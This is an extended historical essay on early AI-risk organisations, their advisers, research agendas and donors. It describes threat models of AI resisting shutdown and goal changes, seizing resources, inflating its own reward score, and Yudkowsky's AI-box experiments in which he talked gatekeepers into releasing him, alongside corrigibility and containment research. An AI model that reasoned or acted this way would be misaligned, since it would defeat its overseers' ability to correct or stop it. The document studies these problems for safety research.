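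The robot also has a reason to make its preferences consistent. Omohundro gives the example of a person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person will keep spending money to travel in circles, and anyone who notices can exploit them. According to a theorem from economics, an agent avoids such traps only if it acts as though it scores every outcome, weights each score by the outcome's probability, and picks the action with the highest total. Omohundro expected that machines able to redesign themselves would move towards this pattern.

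Once the robot has a score to maximise, it has reason to stop anyone changing how it is scored. If somebody changed its goal from chess to draughts, it would play less chess in future, which is a bad outcome by its present goal. Being switched off is just as bad, because a robot that is off plays no chess. Space, time, energy and matter help with nearly every goal, so the robot will also try to get more of them, and the goal of playing chess gives it no reason to care who loses them.

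How strongly the robot resists depends on how open-ended its goal is. Suppose it expects to win 10,000 more games if it stays on and none if somebody unplugs it. Even a 1% chance of preventing the unplugging would gain it 100 games on average, so it will try unless trying would lose it more than that. If its goal is to win one game and it has just done so, it gains nothing by resisting. The argument is therefore strongest for machines that plan far ahead towards a goal they can never finish.

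Omohundro listed some exceptions. A machine might delete part of its goal to save storage space. It might add a desire for revenge, and let others see it, to deter attackers. If its designers carelessly rewarded it for the number in its "games won" register, it could increase the number and stop playing. He regarded most of these cases as odd or avoidable. But a careless reward is surely an easy mistake, and a machine that only inflated its own score might be less dangerous than one that tried to win real games.

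Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalled members of his audiences responding to the argument by standing up, red in the face and screaming. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from a research project at Utrecht University, dismissed the drives as fantasies in its title and took the paper to be about existing kinds of AI. Omohundro did say that the argument applied to every system discussed at the conference, but only once that system had become powerful enough to foresee the effects of its actions. It therefore did not cover a 2008 chess program, which could not foresee being unplugged.

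GiveWell raised a better objection. Omohundro's argument is about agents, which use a model of the world to choose actions that score well. Engineers might build very capable tools, which only answer questions or suggest experiments, long before they build capable agents. The argument would still apply to those agents, but the tools could have changed the situation by then, and people might be much better prepared.

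### Goertzel and the "scary idea"

Ben Goertzel knew the argument well, having co-edited the volume that included Omohundro's paper, but he wanted to build these machines anyway. In 2008 the Singularity Institute and Goertzel's company, Novamente, had paid to start OpenCog, an open-source project that aimed at general intelligence. By 2010 the institute had lost interest in it. Goertzel had given up the title of director of research, but he wrote that he remained an adviser.

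That year Goertzel blogged about his work, and sympathisers of the institute told him they hoped he would fail, so that he didn't kill everybody. He replied in an essay that IEET also carried. He gave the name "scary idea" to the claim that anyone who builds advanced AI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He complained that he had never seen a clear argument for it, so he put one together from four premises:

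1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values would soon drift away from them.
3. Once machines reach a certain level, a "hard takeoff", or sudden leap in intelligence, is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless the machine had a provably safe design, a hard takeoff would probably produce something that did not respect people's right to exist.

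Goertzel found it plausible that a random mind would be unfriendly, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring empathy. He doubted that human values were fragile, since they had changed throughout history and survived. He accepted that a hard takeoff was possible, but only after a machine had very obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. He said he had no strong sense of how likely a takeoff was to end well if it began with a machine that seemed friendly but had not been proven so.

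He also thought that nobody could supply the proof. A proof about a real machine depends on assumptions about physics, which physicists sometimes revise. Nobody knew how to turn "safety" into a precise mathematical goal. He suspected that any intelligent system that could run on an affordable computer would be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design of his own that might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

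He proposed instead that researchers build early systems, such as artificial toddlers, laboratory helpers and video game characters, and study their ethics as well as their abilities. People could then make a much better informed decision about what to do next, and they might even decide to pause. He was more worried about malicious people using early machines than about the machines themselves. He also thought people would die because of delay, since advanced AI could cure diseases, and he joked that his critics' caution was killing his grandma.

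Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, took up the dispute in January 2012 in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), which begins with the two men's shared views. Both thought that involuntary death was bad and that technology could prevent it, that people could improve themselves by merging with machines, and that humanity was on a risky course. They hardly disagreed about whether they wanted the future AI might bring, but they did disagree about how to build it.

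Goertzel's essay acknowledged an obvious objection to his plan from supporters of the institute. If takeoff can happen early and suddenly, the artificial toddler may itself take off before anyone has time to learn from it. One supporter also used Omohundro's reasoning to argue against Goertzel that a machine with vague and drifting goals might build a successor with precise, fixed goals to serve its present ones better. The toddler's good behaviour would then be weak evidence of how its successor would behave. The same supporter conceded that other steps in the case were hard to back with technical arguments.

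Goertzel was right that showing that a disaster is possible doesn't show that it is likely. But he could not say how likely a good outcome was either, and his plan was safe only if there would be a long period in which machines were clever enough to teach us something but too weak to do much harm. He expected such a period and the institute did not, though neither had much evidence in 2010.

### Russell and the wrong objective

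Russell shared the concern about goals but connected it to a familiar problem in computing, that a machine follows its instructions even when they are not what its owner meant. A very intelligent machine might understand what its owner wanted and still pursue the objective its designers had built into it. GiveWell specifies that Russell and Bostrom were not worried about a machine too stupid to understand people.

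An invented example shows why the same wrong objective does more damage in a more capable machine. A machine divides 100 units of electricity between a factory and the nearby town, and its objective is to maximise the factory's output. The owner cares about both, and their satisfaction equals the factory's share multiplied by the town's. An even split gives 50 × 50 = 2,500. If the machine can move only five units from that split, the factory gets 55 and the town gets 45, and the owner's satisfaction falls by 1% to 2,475. If it can move everything, the factory gets 100, the town gets nothing, and the owner's satisfaction falls to zero.

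Russell complained that many critics attacked a different argument, one about conscious machines driven by negative emotions such as resentment. GiveWell agreed with him after looking hard for better objections. However, it called its own overview shallow, and it employed Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's former executive director, as an analyst.

On this view, the remedy is better computer science. FLI's call for research proposals, which followed the priorities Russell had helped to write, distinguished verification (whether engineers built the system correctly) from validity (whether they built the correct system). In the electricity example, a perfectly verified machine would still ruin the town. FLI also asked for work on security against manipulation and on keeping control of a system after it starts running. GiveWell's advisers Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt were also interested in programs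 that learn people's goals. One way to do this is inverse reinforcement learning, a method Russell helped to develop, in which a machine infers what somebody wants from their behaviour. The machine could still infer the wrong thing, but its designers would not have to write down everything people value.

Unlike Kurzweil, Russell did not tie his case to a date. His case also does not depend on an intelligence explosion, since an ordinary program with a bad objective can already do some harm. This probably made his case easier for other AI researchers to accept.

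### One danger among several

Price claimed less about the future than any of the others. He wrote about the singularity in the New York Times in January 2013, and *Is AI scary?* (Dechter, 2013) summarised his argument that the possible danger makes a singularity important, whether or not one is likely. Dechter, who had spent months struggling to write an AI algorithm, said he was not remotely worried. His difficulties were good evidence that intelligent machines would not arrive soon, but weaker evidence about what such machines would do if they came later.

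Price's argument is about stakes. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing seven billion people amounts to seven million expected deaths, which would justify paying a few researchers to look into it. But the same calculation applies to any imaginable catastrophe, so it cannot show that AI deserves more attention than a new virus. CSER avoided choosing between dangers by studying several together.

Rees had wider worries from the beginning. In 2003 he gave civilisation no better than an even chance of surviving the twenty-first century. This was the bleakest estimate any of these advisers had published by then, but it cannot be read as his estimate of the risk from AI, because it covers every cause, including war and bioterrorism, and concerns the collapse of civilisation rather than extinction. George Church's views are even harder to determine. The FLI letter he signed called for work on safety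 and did not commit him to any forecast.

### Comparing the forecasts

Few advisers in the table gave a date or a probability. A dash means the person gave no date or rough range in these statements.

| Person | Expected date | Chance of disaster | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Human-level AI in 2029, singularity in 2045 | No figure | Continue, and build defences |
| De Grey | Declined to say | No figure | Build a friendly AI before anyone builds a dangerous one |
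| Goertzel | – | Possible, odds unknown | Build early systems and study them |
| Yudkowsky | – | Highly likely without a safe design, in Goertzel's summary | Solve control first |
| Bostrom | Surveyed researchers, many of whom thought 10 to 40 years plausible | Extinction possible, no figure | Prepare control before superintelligence |
| Omohundro | – | Harm likely unless designers prevent it | Design goals very carefully |
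| Russell | – | No figure | Make safety part of AI research |
| Price | – | Worth studying even if unlikely | Study it now |
| Rees | – | At least even odds of civilisation's collapse by 2100, from all causes | Study several dangers together |

The most important question was how suddenly machines would overtake people, because a slower change would leave more time to learn from mistakes. Yudkowsky and Bostrom feared that there would be no second chance. Goertzel expected years of warning, and Kurzweil expected people to improve alongside the machines. GiveWell offered evidence for both sides. Chess programs took decades to go from strong amateur play to beating every human, which suggests a slow change. But evolution had little time to improve the human brain after our line split from other apes, and that small improvement gave humans control over the fate of most other species. The chess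 record is more direct evidence about speed, but people were improving those programs, and a machine that improved itself might do so at a different pace.

They also disagreed about whether machines would be safe by default. Kurzweil believed that machines would inherit human values by merging with human bodies. Omohundro and Russell thought that a machine would have only the goals its designers gave it, and would pursue them to extremes. Their argument seems stronger, at least for machines separate from people, because Kurzweil's depends on a merger that might come too late or never happen.

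The dispute over whether to hurry was partly about numbers. De Grey's figure of 100,000 deaths a day comes to 36.5 million a year, about half a per cent of the seven billion people then alive. If a safe superintelligence would end those deaths at once, and only people already alive count, a year's delay would be worth it if it cut the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point. That looks worthwhile to somebody who thinks the risk is 50%, but if the risk is 0.1%, even a year's delay that removed it entirely would lose more lives than it saved. Anyone who also counts future generations will accept a much longer delay.

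In 2015 hardly anyone on either side of the debate over AI risk wanted to stop AI research. In *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, Krakovna (2015) reported the blogger Scott Alexander's finding that believers and sceptics both wanted a few bright people to start working on the problem and both opposed bans. FLI had an interest in showing that the field agreed, and Alexander had profiled only researchers with strong stated opinions. Still, the fiercest arguments were about what to do when machines became much more capable, and those did not have to be settled in 2015.

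### Changes of mind

Some of the advisers had changed their position by the 2020s. In March 2023 Russell, Tallinn, Musk and Max Tegmark signed an FLI letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. This went further than the research programme they had backed in 2015, though it was far short of a permanent ban. Yudkowsky, who had founded an institute in 2000 to build a superintelligence, moved furthest, and by 2025 he was calling for an international agreement not to build one.

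Other apparent changes are harder to judge. Goertzel endorsed *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001 and attacked the institute's central claim in 2010, but he could have admired the work without accepting the claim. That year he also named Bostrom, Robin Hanson and Kurzweil as thinkers who knew the scary idea and rejected it. *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (Goertzel 2015) describes Bostrom as warning of a major existential risk and wanting heavy regulation of advanced AI. Bostrom may have become more worried in between, but he had been writing about machine intelligence as an existential risk since about 2001, and some readers in 2010 already doubted that Goertzel had described his view correctly.

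Kurzweil's predictions have hardly changed. He published a sequel in 2024, and when Science Friday, an American radio programme, asked whether he still expected the singularity in 2045, he answered, "I'm sticking with that prediction." He has also kept his date of 2029 for human-level AI, according to *„Profetul” singularității*, from the Romanian news outlet Mediafax.

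## Whether advisers' beliefs shaped the research

Advisers with strong beliefs may have steered the institutes' research, or founders and staff may have decided what to study and then invited people who already agreed with them. Both processes would produce the same list of advisers, so the best evidence is what an institute was studying before an adviser arrived and what it changed afterwards. Whom the institutes credited also matters, because they had good reason to mention help from a famous adviser. If they didn't mention any, the adviser probably gave little.

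### The Singularity Institute's first change of direction

Campos and Schiff write in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that until 2005 the Singularity Institute mainly wanted to speed up the development of advanced AI. It turned to the dangers that year, they write, after its staff realised that a superintelligence might do people great harm or even wipe them out. They don't credit any adviser with the change.

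Yudkowsky (2001) was already looking for ways to make an AI benevolent in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. In 2002, according to Timelines Wiki, he twice played an AI locked in a box while another person acted as gatekeeper, and both times the gatekeeper let him out. He probably would not have run these experiments unless he already doubted that people could keep a clever machine under control.

The institute also continued planning to build an AI long after 2005. In May 2007 it described its mission as "developing safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities. Its 2013 mission statement still allowed it to build a smarter-than-human intelligence "as necessary". So the founders began to worry in the institute's first few years but gave up the plan to build an AI gradually, over the following decade or more.

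Neither change seems to have followed an adviser's arrival. Timelines Wiki dates Peter Thiel's appointment to the board of advisers to February 2006, and the staff were already worried by then. Aubrey de Grey praised the institute's defensive purpose the same year, so the institute must already have had that purpose.

Nick Bostrom's influence is harder to judge. In 2005 Yudkowsky wrote chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom was editing with Milan Ćirković, including one on AI as a positive and negative factor in global risk. Bostrom may have encouraged him to think about what could go wrong, as the editor of a book about catastrophes naturally would. But he would have done so as an editor, not as an adviser, and Yudkowsky had already been writing about unfriendly machines for four years.

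People outside the institute also gave it advice. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a participant in the online debates recalls arguing in 2004 that the institute might do more good by drawing attention to the dangers of unsafe AI. The institute did roughly that about twenty years later, so this advice probably wasn't the reason.

### Goertzel's limited power

Ben Goertzel probably had little influence on the institute's research beyond his own project, OpenCog, even though he became its director of research in September 2007. Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Ben Goertzel* describes him as responsible for overseeing the direction of the research division. But in his 2010 essay for IEET, he wrote that he had never directed any of the institute's research except OpenCog. He said that other people ran everything else, and that occasional talks about working together more closely came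 to nothing. His account is more believable, because people rarely understate their own importance in an old job.

Ben Goertzel did influence the Singularity Institute's research while he was there. The institute backed his OpenCog project, and Google Summer of Code supported eleven interns who worked on it in 2008. But he couldn't keep the project going there once the institute lost interest, and his title then became nominal.

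Goertzel had even less effect as an adviser. In 2010 he wanted researchers to build simple early systems and learn from their behaviour. Within three years the institute had moved in nearly the opposite direction, towards mathematics that did not require building anything. He also doesn't fit the rival theory perfectly, because the institute kept him as an adviser even though he openly rejected its central claim. He had been a colleague first, though, and it was probably easier to leave him on the list than to remove him.

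### The turn to mathematics

The institute began to change again when Luke Muehlhauser became executive director in November 2011. A year later it held its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection, where researchers discussed how a machine could reason reliably about uncertain things and about itself. In December 2012 it handed over its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, and the following month it renamed itself MIRI.

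Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and an outside critic of the institute, may have influenced its research. He questioned the staff about their plans in 2011 and published a long critique in May 2012, objecting that the work was speculative, had little empirical basis and might never produce measurable results. Timelines Wiki reports that his criticism led the institute to reconsider its research priorities. If so, the institute addressed only part of it, because theorems are easier to check than speculation but are no more empirical.

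By 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had three research objectives. Highly reliable agent design was about how to build a system that dependably pursues the goals people give it. Value learning was about how a system could learn goals that match human values. Error tolerance was about how to build a system that cooperates when its operators correct it, since programmers will make mistakes.

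Giving a machine the right goal, keeping that goal stable and making sure people can correct the machine are separate problems. A machine that manages a hospital's medicines might reliably pursue its goal and still do harm if the goal was only to cut costs. It might also learn the right goal from the doctors and then lose it while rewriting its own software. In either case the doctors would need to step in, which they could do only if the machine let them.

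In its overview for journalists, MIRI named Nate Soares, who had joined in April 2014, as the main author of most of the technical agenda, and said that Yudkowsky's work had "heavily shaped" the research. Its entries for Stuart Russell, Bostrom and Max Tegmark described their careers and reputations but did not credit them for the agenda. Journalists would have been impressed to hear that Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, had helped to design it, so MIRI had a reason to mention any such help.

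Russell had taken notice of the institute years before it listed him as an adviser. The third edition of his textbook, published in December 2009, was the first to mention Yudkowsky and Friendly AI. MIRI may also have taken some ideas from Russell. Its work on value learning has a lot in common with inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell had described in a 1998 paper and developed with Andrew Ng two years later. But MIRI could have read those papers whether or not Russell was an adviser.

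### How Bostrom came to write *Superintelligence*

FHI apparently had no advisory board, so the question is who influenced Bostrom. He was interested in the subject before the Singularity Institute existed. In a 1997 paper, he predicted that enough computing power for human-level AI would become available between 2004 and 2024.

His institute spent its first years mainly on other things. Its first major project, on human enhancement, received funding from the European Union, and Sandberg quotes a complaint from around that time that chasing academic grants forced FHI to do less relevant work. Around 2010 the staff concluded that enhancement would probably matter less in the coming years than AI and global catastrophes. Funders therefore visibly affected what FHI studied, though they did not choose AI for it.

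Campos and Schiff trace *Superintelligence* to more than a decade of conversations on mailing lists between Bostrom and members of MIRI. They say the book drew largely on ideas from people at MIRI and FHI. Their account of the mailing lists relies on earlier research. Their chronology needs checking, because they date both FHI's founding and the book's publication too early, but the dates do support a span of more than a decade. One of the lists, SL4, which covered transhumanism, superintelligent AI and existential risks, opened in February 2000, and the book came out in 2014.

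Sandberg describes the writing of the book without mentioning any mailing list. He remembers a study group at FHI that discussed the chapters as Bostrom wrote them and also produced separate papers. FHI circulated an early manuscript in January 2011 at its first conference on AI, where Demis Hassabis of the new company DeepMind gave a talk. It then hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. In December 2012, after another Oxford conference, people from FHI and MIRI discussed their plans over breakfast. The two accounts are compatible, because Bostrom could have come across an idea on a mailing list and developed it later with his colleagues.

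Steve Omohundro's argument about machines' drives took a similar route. He presented a version of it at the Singularity Institute's 2007 conference. In 2012 Bostrom published a paper on what FHI called the instrumental convergence thesis, which makes much the same point. The paper also covered the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a machine will not become kind merely by becoming more intelligent. Sandberg says FHI "formalized" discussions already under way among people concerned with AI safety.

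Both theses became central to *Superintelligence*. MIRI's staff had therefore helped to shape the thinking of Bostrom, whom MIRI listed as an adviser. The network clearly influenced the book through years of argument among its members, and Bostrom's title at MIRI had little to do with it.

### Rees and the range of CSER's work

The claim that Martin Rees widened CSER's programme from AI to biology and climate rests on a single April 2015 report by Hebden. It is plausible, because Rees had been warning about several kinds of catastrophe since 2003, while Jaan Tallinn had talked to Huw Price mainly about AI. But Rees was one of CSER's three founders, so if the report is right, the change came from a founder rather than an adviser.

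Other people could have had the same effect. CSER's first executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had been an administrator at FHI. In 2008 FHI had held a conference on global catastrophic risks where AI was only one of several topics, so CSER already had a model for a broad programme.

CSER's work on biology also grew because outsiders asked for it. The German government's scientific attaché approached the centre in October 2013, and the two organised a meeting on existential risk the following September. This contact led to workshops on biotechnology and flu transmission, and Price told Hebden that CSER's European partners were particularly interested in biological risks.

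In March 2015, CSER opened a monthly seminar series with a debate about experiments that had made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch multiplied the small chance of an accident by the enormous number of people a pandemic could kill, and calculated that each year of such work in one laboratory was equivalent to at least 2,000 deaths. The biologist Derek Smith, who had worked on one of the studies, answered that governments needed the results to decide whether to prepare for a pandemic that could arise naturally.

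Some advisers did take part in CSER's work on biology. A photograph in Sandberg's history shows Russell, Bostrom and the conservation scientist William Sutherland in Berlin in September 2014, after a biosecurity workshop at the German foreign ministry. Neither Russell nor Bostrom is likely to have pushed CSER towards biology, since both were much better known for their work on AI. They probably went because CSER was already working in that field.

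### The 2015 research priorities

The case that advisers shaped the research is strongest at FLI. It was less than a year old at the start of 2015 and had no established research programme. Russell then wrote one with Tegmark, FLI's president, and Dewey of FHI. Janos Kramar and Richard Mallah contributed heavily to the first draft. The writers also thanked eighteen people by name for feedback, including Erik Brynjolfsson, Francesca Rossi, Murray Shanahan and Muehlhauser.

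The short-term half of the Future of Life Institute's paper covers problems that had already begun or soon would. It starts with the economic questions of which jobs machines would take first, what would happen to wages, and whether GDP per head would still be a useful measure of prosperity. This part draws on Brynjolfsson's books and articles, so a second adviser influenced the programme. The part on law includes a hypothetical case in which self-driving cars halve the roughly 40,000 annual deaths on American roads, and their makers might get 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 letters of thanks. It also covers whether autonomy could be defined precisely enough to ban autonomous weapons.

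The rest of the short-term half concerns computer science. When engineers verify a system, they prove that if the environment meets certain assumptions, the system's behaviour will meet certain requirements. Even a perfect proof is little help if the assumptions don't hold in the real world or the engineers chose the wrong requirements.

Russell's textbook illustrates a wrong requirement with a robot vacuum cleaner that has to clean up as much dirt as possible. The designers should have asked for a clean floor instead. If there are 10 grams of dirt on the floor, a robot that cleans it up once scores 10. A robot that keeps emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt can score 1,000 after a hundred rounds, but the room gets no cleaner.

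The long-term half is about machines that might surpass people at most intellectual tasks. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark argued that the chance of such machines was not negligible, though they did not claim they were likely. A modest investment in research was therefore sensible, they argued, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire. To show how badly experts can misjudge such things, they recalled that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

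The insurance comparison is persuasive but imperfect, because insurers know roughly how many houses burn down each year and nobody has a similar record for superintelligence. Rutherford's mistake shows that a confident expert can be wrong, but many technologies that experts dismissed never arrived. These weaknesses matter less when the proposal is only to fund some research.

The writers then took worries about superintelligence and restated them as problems for computer scientists, under the same four headings as in the short-term half:

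| Worry | Heading | Proposed research |
|---|---|---|
| A machine rewrites itself and loses its safeguards | Verification | Prove that safety properties survive repeated changes to the software |
| A machine pursues a goal its makers didn't intend | Validity | Find ways for machines to learn human preferences, and test whether learned concepts still work in very new situations |
| A machine does harm outside the laboratory | Security | Build secure "containers" and detect unusual behaviour |
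| A machine resists being switched off | Control | Design systems that accept correction |
| A machine seizes resources | Control | Study goals with a limited scope |

Self-modifying machines raise a real mathematical difficulty. Suppose a machine will hand over to a new version of itself only if it can prove that the new version's actions are safe. The new version will act on whatever it proves, so the old one must show that everything the new one can prove is true. If both use the same axioms, the old machine must prove that its own axioms never lead to a falsehood. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system powerful enough to do ordinary arithmetic can prove this about itself. The machine could trust a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

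MIRI and FHI researchers called a system "corrigible" if it does not resist when people try to correct it or shut it down. A machine that expects 100 points if it keeps working and none if somebody switches it off has a reason to disable the switch. If its designers also awarded it 100 points for being switched off, it would have no reason to prefer either outcome, but also no reason to keep the switch in working order. If they awarded 101, it would try to get itself switched off. In 2015 nobody had a complete solution, but making a system corrigible was recognisably a problem of designing a scoring rule, which AI researchers do all the time.

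The writers left the intelligence explosion until the end and relied on the authority of a 2008–09 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which they quoted. Its members were mostly sceptical of an explosion but still wanted more research on it. A reader could therefore accept the whole programme while thinking that an explosion was nonsense. The writers also firmly rejected the charge that their concerns were "anti-AI".

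Much of the long-term half of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) paper came from MIRI and FHI. The paper cites at least six MIRI technical reports from 2014 and refers to *Superintelligence* about as often. It also cites Omohundro's 2007 talk and Bostrom's 2012 paper for the idea that staying switched on is a natural subgoal. Russell's contributions are easiest to recognise in inverse reinforcement learning, the examples from his textbook and the emphasis on ordinary engineering. He had a large influence on how FLI described the problem and on which researchers could see themselves working on it, but less on what the problem was, because staff at the older institutes had been defining it for more than a decade.

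### What lasted and what the institutes dropped

FLI's 2015 priorities were still useful to researchers in 2020, when the research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* presented many of its proposals as ways of pursuing them. *ARCHES* also points out that MIRI's agenda did not directly address AI systems that serve several people or groups at once. FLI's priorities came closer to addressing such systems in their questions about law and ethics, partly because they had drawn on more disciplines.

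Campos and Schiff report that safety researchers still widely use the early terms "agents", "corrigibility" and "alignment", which means matching an AI's goals to human values, but that large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots, have led researchers to adapt some of these ideas. This was perhaps inevitable, because MIRI had reasoned about machines whose makers wrote down an explicit goal, while companies train language models on enormous amounts of text and can't simply look up what goals, if any, the models have acquired. Campos and Schiff also report the criticism that few people at MIRI and FHI had a background in technical AI research, so their concepts might not fit real systems. The survival of "alignment" is only partial evidence that the early theories were right, since a word can stay popular while its meaning changes.

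FHI left behind several broader concepts, which Sandberg describes as almost commonplace in discussions of humanity's future, though he worked there for most of its existence and may overrate them. One is the information hazard, a truth that does harm when it spreads. Another is the unilateralist's curse, which affects groups in which any one member can act for everyone. If 20 laboratories each have a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous discovery safe to publish, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

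Not all of FHI's researchers accepted the picture of AI in *Superintelligence*. Eric Drexler, who had joined the institute in 2011, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that much of the work on AI safety focused too much on agents with goals of their own. He thought companies were more likely to build many AI services, each doing a particular task, and that this could bring many of the benefits with less of the risk.

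The institutes abandoned plenty of other work. The Singularity Institute started a programming language for AI, called Flare, in 2001 and cancelled it in 2003. FHI moved on from human enhancement and handed its research on risk in the insurance industry to another group at Oxford. The Singularity Institute's plan to build a Friendly AI has faded so completely that, according to *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, it now takes some searching to find proof of it.

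MIRI also gave up mathematical research as its main activity over several years. In 2016 its researchers published a well-regarded paper on logical induction, a way of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. In 2018 it decided to keep much of its work private by default because it feared that some results could be dangerous in the wrong hands, so the next few years are hard to judge from outside. Yudkowsky published a list of reasons to expect disaster in 2022, and after ChatGPT made AI a political subject, MIRI shifted its attention to governments. In 2024 it set up a team to study the technical side of regulation, according to Timelines Wiki.

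Public warning became the other half of the new strategy. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. The founder and the former executive director led this change too, and there is no sign that an adviser prompted it. Goertzel was as unconvinced as he had been fifteen years earlier. Shapira's *Dr Ben Goertzel vs Liron Shapira* links to Goertzel's reply, "Why 'Everyone Dies' Gets AGI All Wrong".

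The Future of Life Institute still works on autonomous weapons policy, one of Russell's causes from 2015. In September 2026, it reported on a forum in New York that it had sponsored with six governments and several other organisations. Ministers and United Nations officials there called on states to start negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons that November.

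## Whether the networks brought in the money

The early donors came from the same small circle as the advisers, and some were advisers themselves. But most of the large donors already cared about superintelligence, or about ambitious technology in general, before any institute gave them a title, so the network's effect is easier to see in which organisations they funded, and when, than in whether they gave at all.

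### Thiel and the Singularity Institute

Peter Thiel started funding the Singularity Institute before he became an adviser, so the title looks more like a result of the gift than its cause. On 20 December 2005 the institute opened a fundraising drive in which he matched other people's donations up to $100,000. Timelines Wiki dates the end of the drive to 19 February 2006, the month he joined the board of advisers.

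In May 2007 the institute announced a second drive, with $400,000 in matching funds. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) and Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* (2007) both said Thiel was backing it. But the announcement that Fight Aging! quoted thanks "matching fund donors" in the plural, and Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation* puts his share at half. Live Forever Club is a weak source, but its figure fits the announcement better, so Thiel probably offered $200,000.

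The institute's second appeal came with a ten-minute video that included interviews with Aubrey de Grey and Christine Peterson. Later accounts and biographies list both as advisers, and they helped directly with fundraising by appearing in the video, though it is impossible to say how many viewers gave because of them.

Matching also makes a donor's effect hard to measure. Thiel's matching offer brought in $200,000 if it persuaded other people to give $100,000 they would otherwise have kept, but only his own $100,000 if they would have given anyway.

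Peter Thiel later made a matching offer to his rich acquaintances at an event for "breakthrough philanthropy". He offered to match each guest's gifts to eight groups, including the Singularity Institute and the Foresight Institute, up to $1,000 per group. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes* estimated that about 200 people came, so each group could have received at most about $200,000 from him.

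MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists $1,627,000 in total donations to MIRI from the Thiel Foundation. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Entrepreneur Gives $3.5-Million for Anti-Aging Research* (2006) reported that in September 2006 Thiel promised more than twice that, $3.5 million, to de Grey's Methuselah Foundation for research on ageing. AI was one of several futurist causes Thiel supported, and not the one he gave the most money to. This suggests that he gave out of a general enthusiasm for radical technology more than because he had come to share Yudkowsky's fears.

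### The DeepMind introduction

The institute's connection with Thiel also helped to finance DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg founded with others in 2010. The company's stated aim was to develop artificial general intelligence, the technology the institute feared. Campos and Schiff, drawing on a book by the journalist Cade Metz, report that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Legg to Thiel, who became the company's first investor.

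A rich person who expects machines to surpass people has a reason to fund safety research. The same belief is a reason to invest in the company that might build such machines first, because the company could become extremely valuable, and perhaps because an investor can hope to influence it. In 2010 most investors would probably have found DeepMind's aim absurd, but the Singularity Institute's main donor already thought it was possible, and Yudkowsky was in a position to tell DeepMind's founders so.

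Hassabis and Legg might have found another investor, so nobody can say how much the introduction sped up the company's work. But if it made a difference, it helped fund faster progress towards powerful AI when there was hardly any money for making such AI safe.

Jaan Tallinn also invested on both sides. Longterm Wiki's *Jaan Tallinn* lists him as an early investor in DeepMind and leader of the AI company Anthropic's $124 million investment round in 2021. The profile is machine-written and needs checking against better sources.

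### Martin and Tallinn

James Martin's money reached the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) through the Oxford school he had endowed, and there is no sign that an adviser asked for it. His gift is good evidence that he wanted research on the long-term future, but little evidence of whether he worried about superintelligence, which was not FHI's main subject at the time. Once the school stopped funding it, FHI had to find donors who cared about its own subjects.

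Tallinn was one of the people who did care. He was already trying to persuade others of the danger when he shared a taxi with Huw Price in 2011, and the Longterm Wiki profile traces his interest to Yudkowsky's influence in 2009. If that is right, Tallinn became convinced through the network before he held any position in it.

Tallinn and another donor, Edwin Evans, matched other people's gifts to the Singularity Institute. By 30 April 2026, MIRI had credited Tallinn with $1,631,447, which was $4,447 more than it credited to the Thiel Foundation. MIRI's figures for recent donors include matching money that their gifts attracted, so Tallinn may have paid less than this himself. But he also gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which MIRI lists separately at $3,372,000.

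Tallinn's early support for CSER, which he helped to found, is harder to quantify. At the Future of Life Institute (FLI), his most important payment was for the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015, which he funded alone, according to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). FLI spent $2.9 million that year, 5% of it on conferences, mainly this one, so the meeting probably cost no more than about $145,000. Within two weeks of its start, Elon Musk had promised nearly seventy times as much.

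### Musk's $10 million

Musk attended the conference and announced his gift on 15 January 2015, after FLI had published its open letter. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes his explanation: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." He added that he agreed with them. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) gives FLI's own interpretation, that seeing so many researchers agree moved him to donate.

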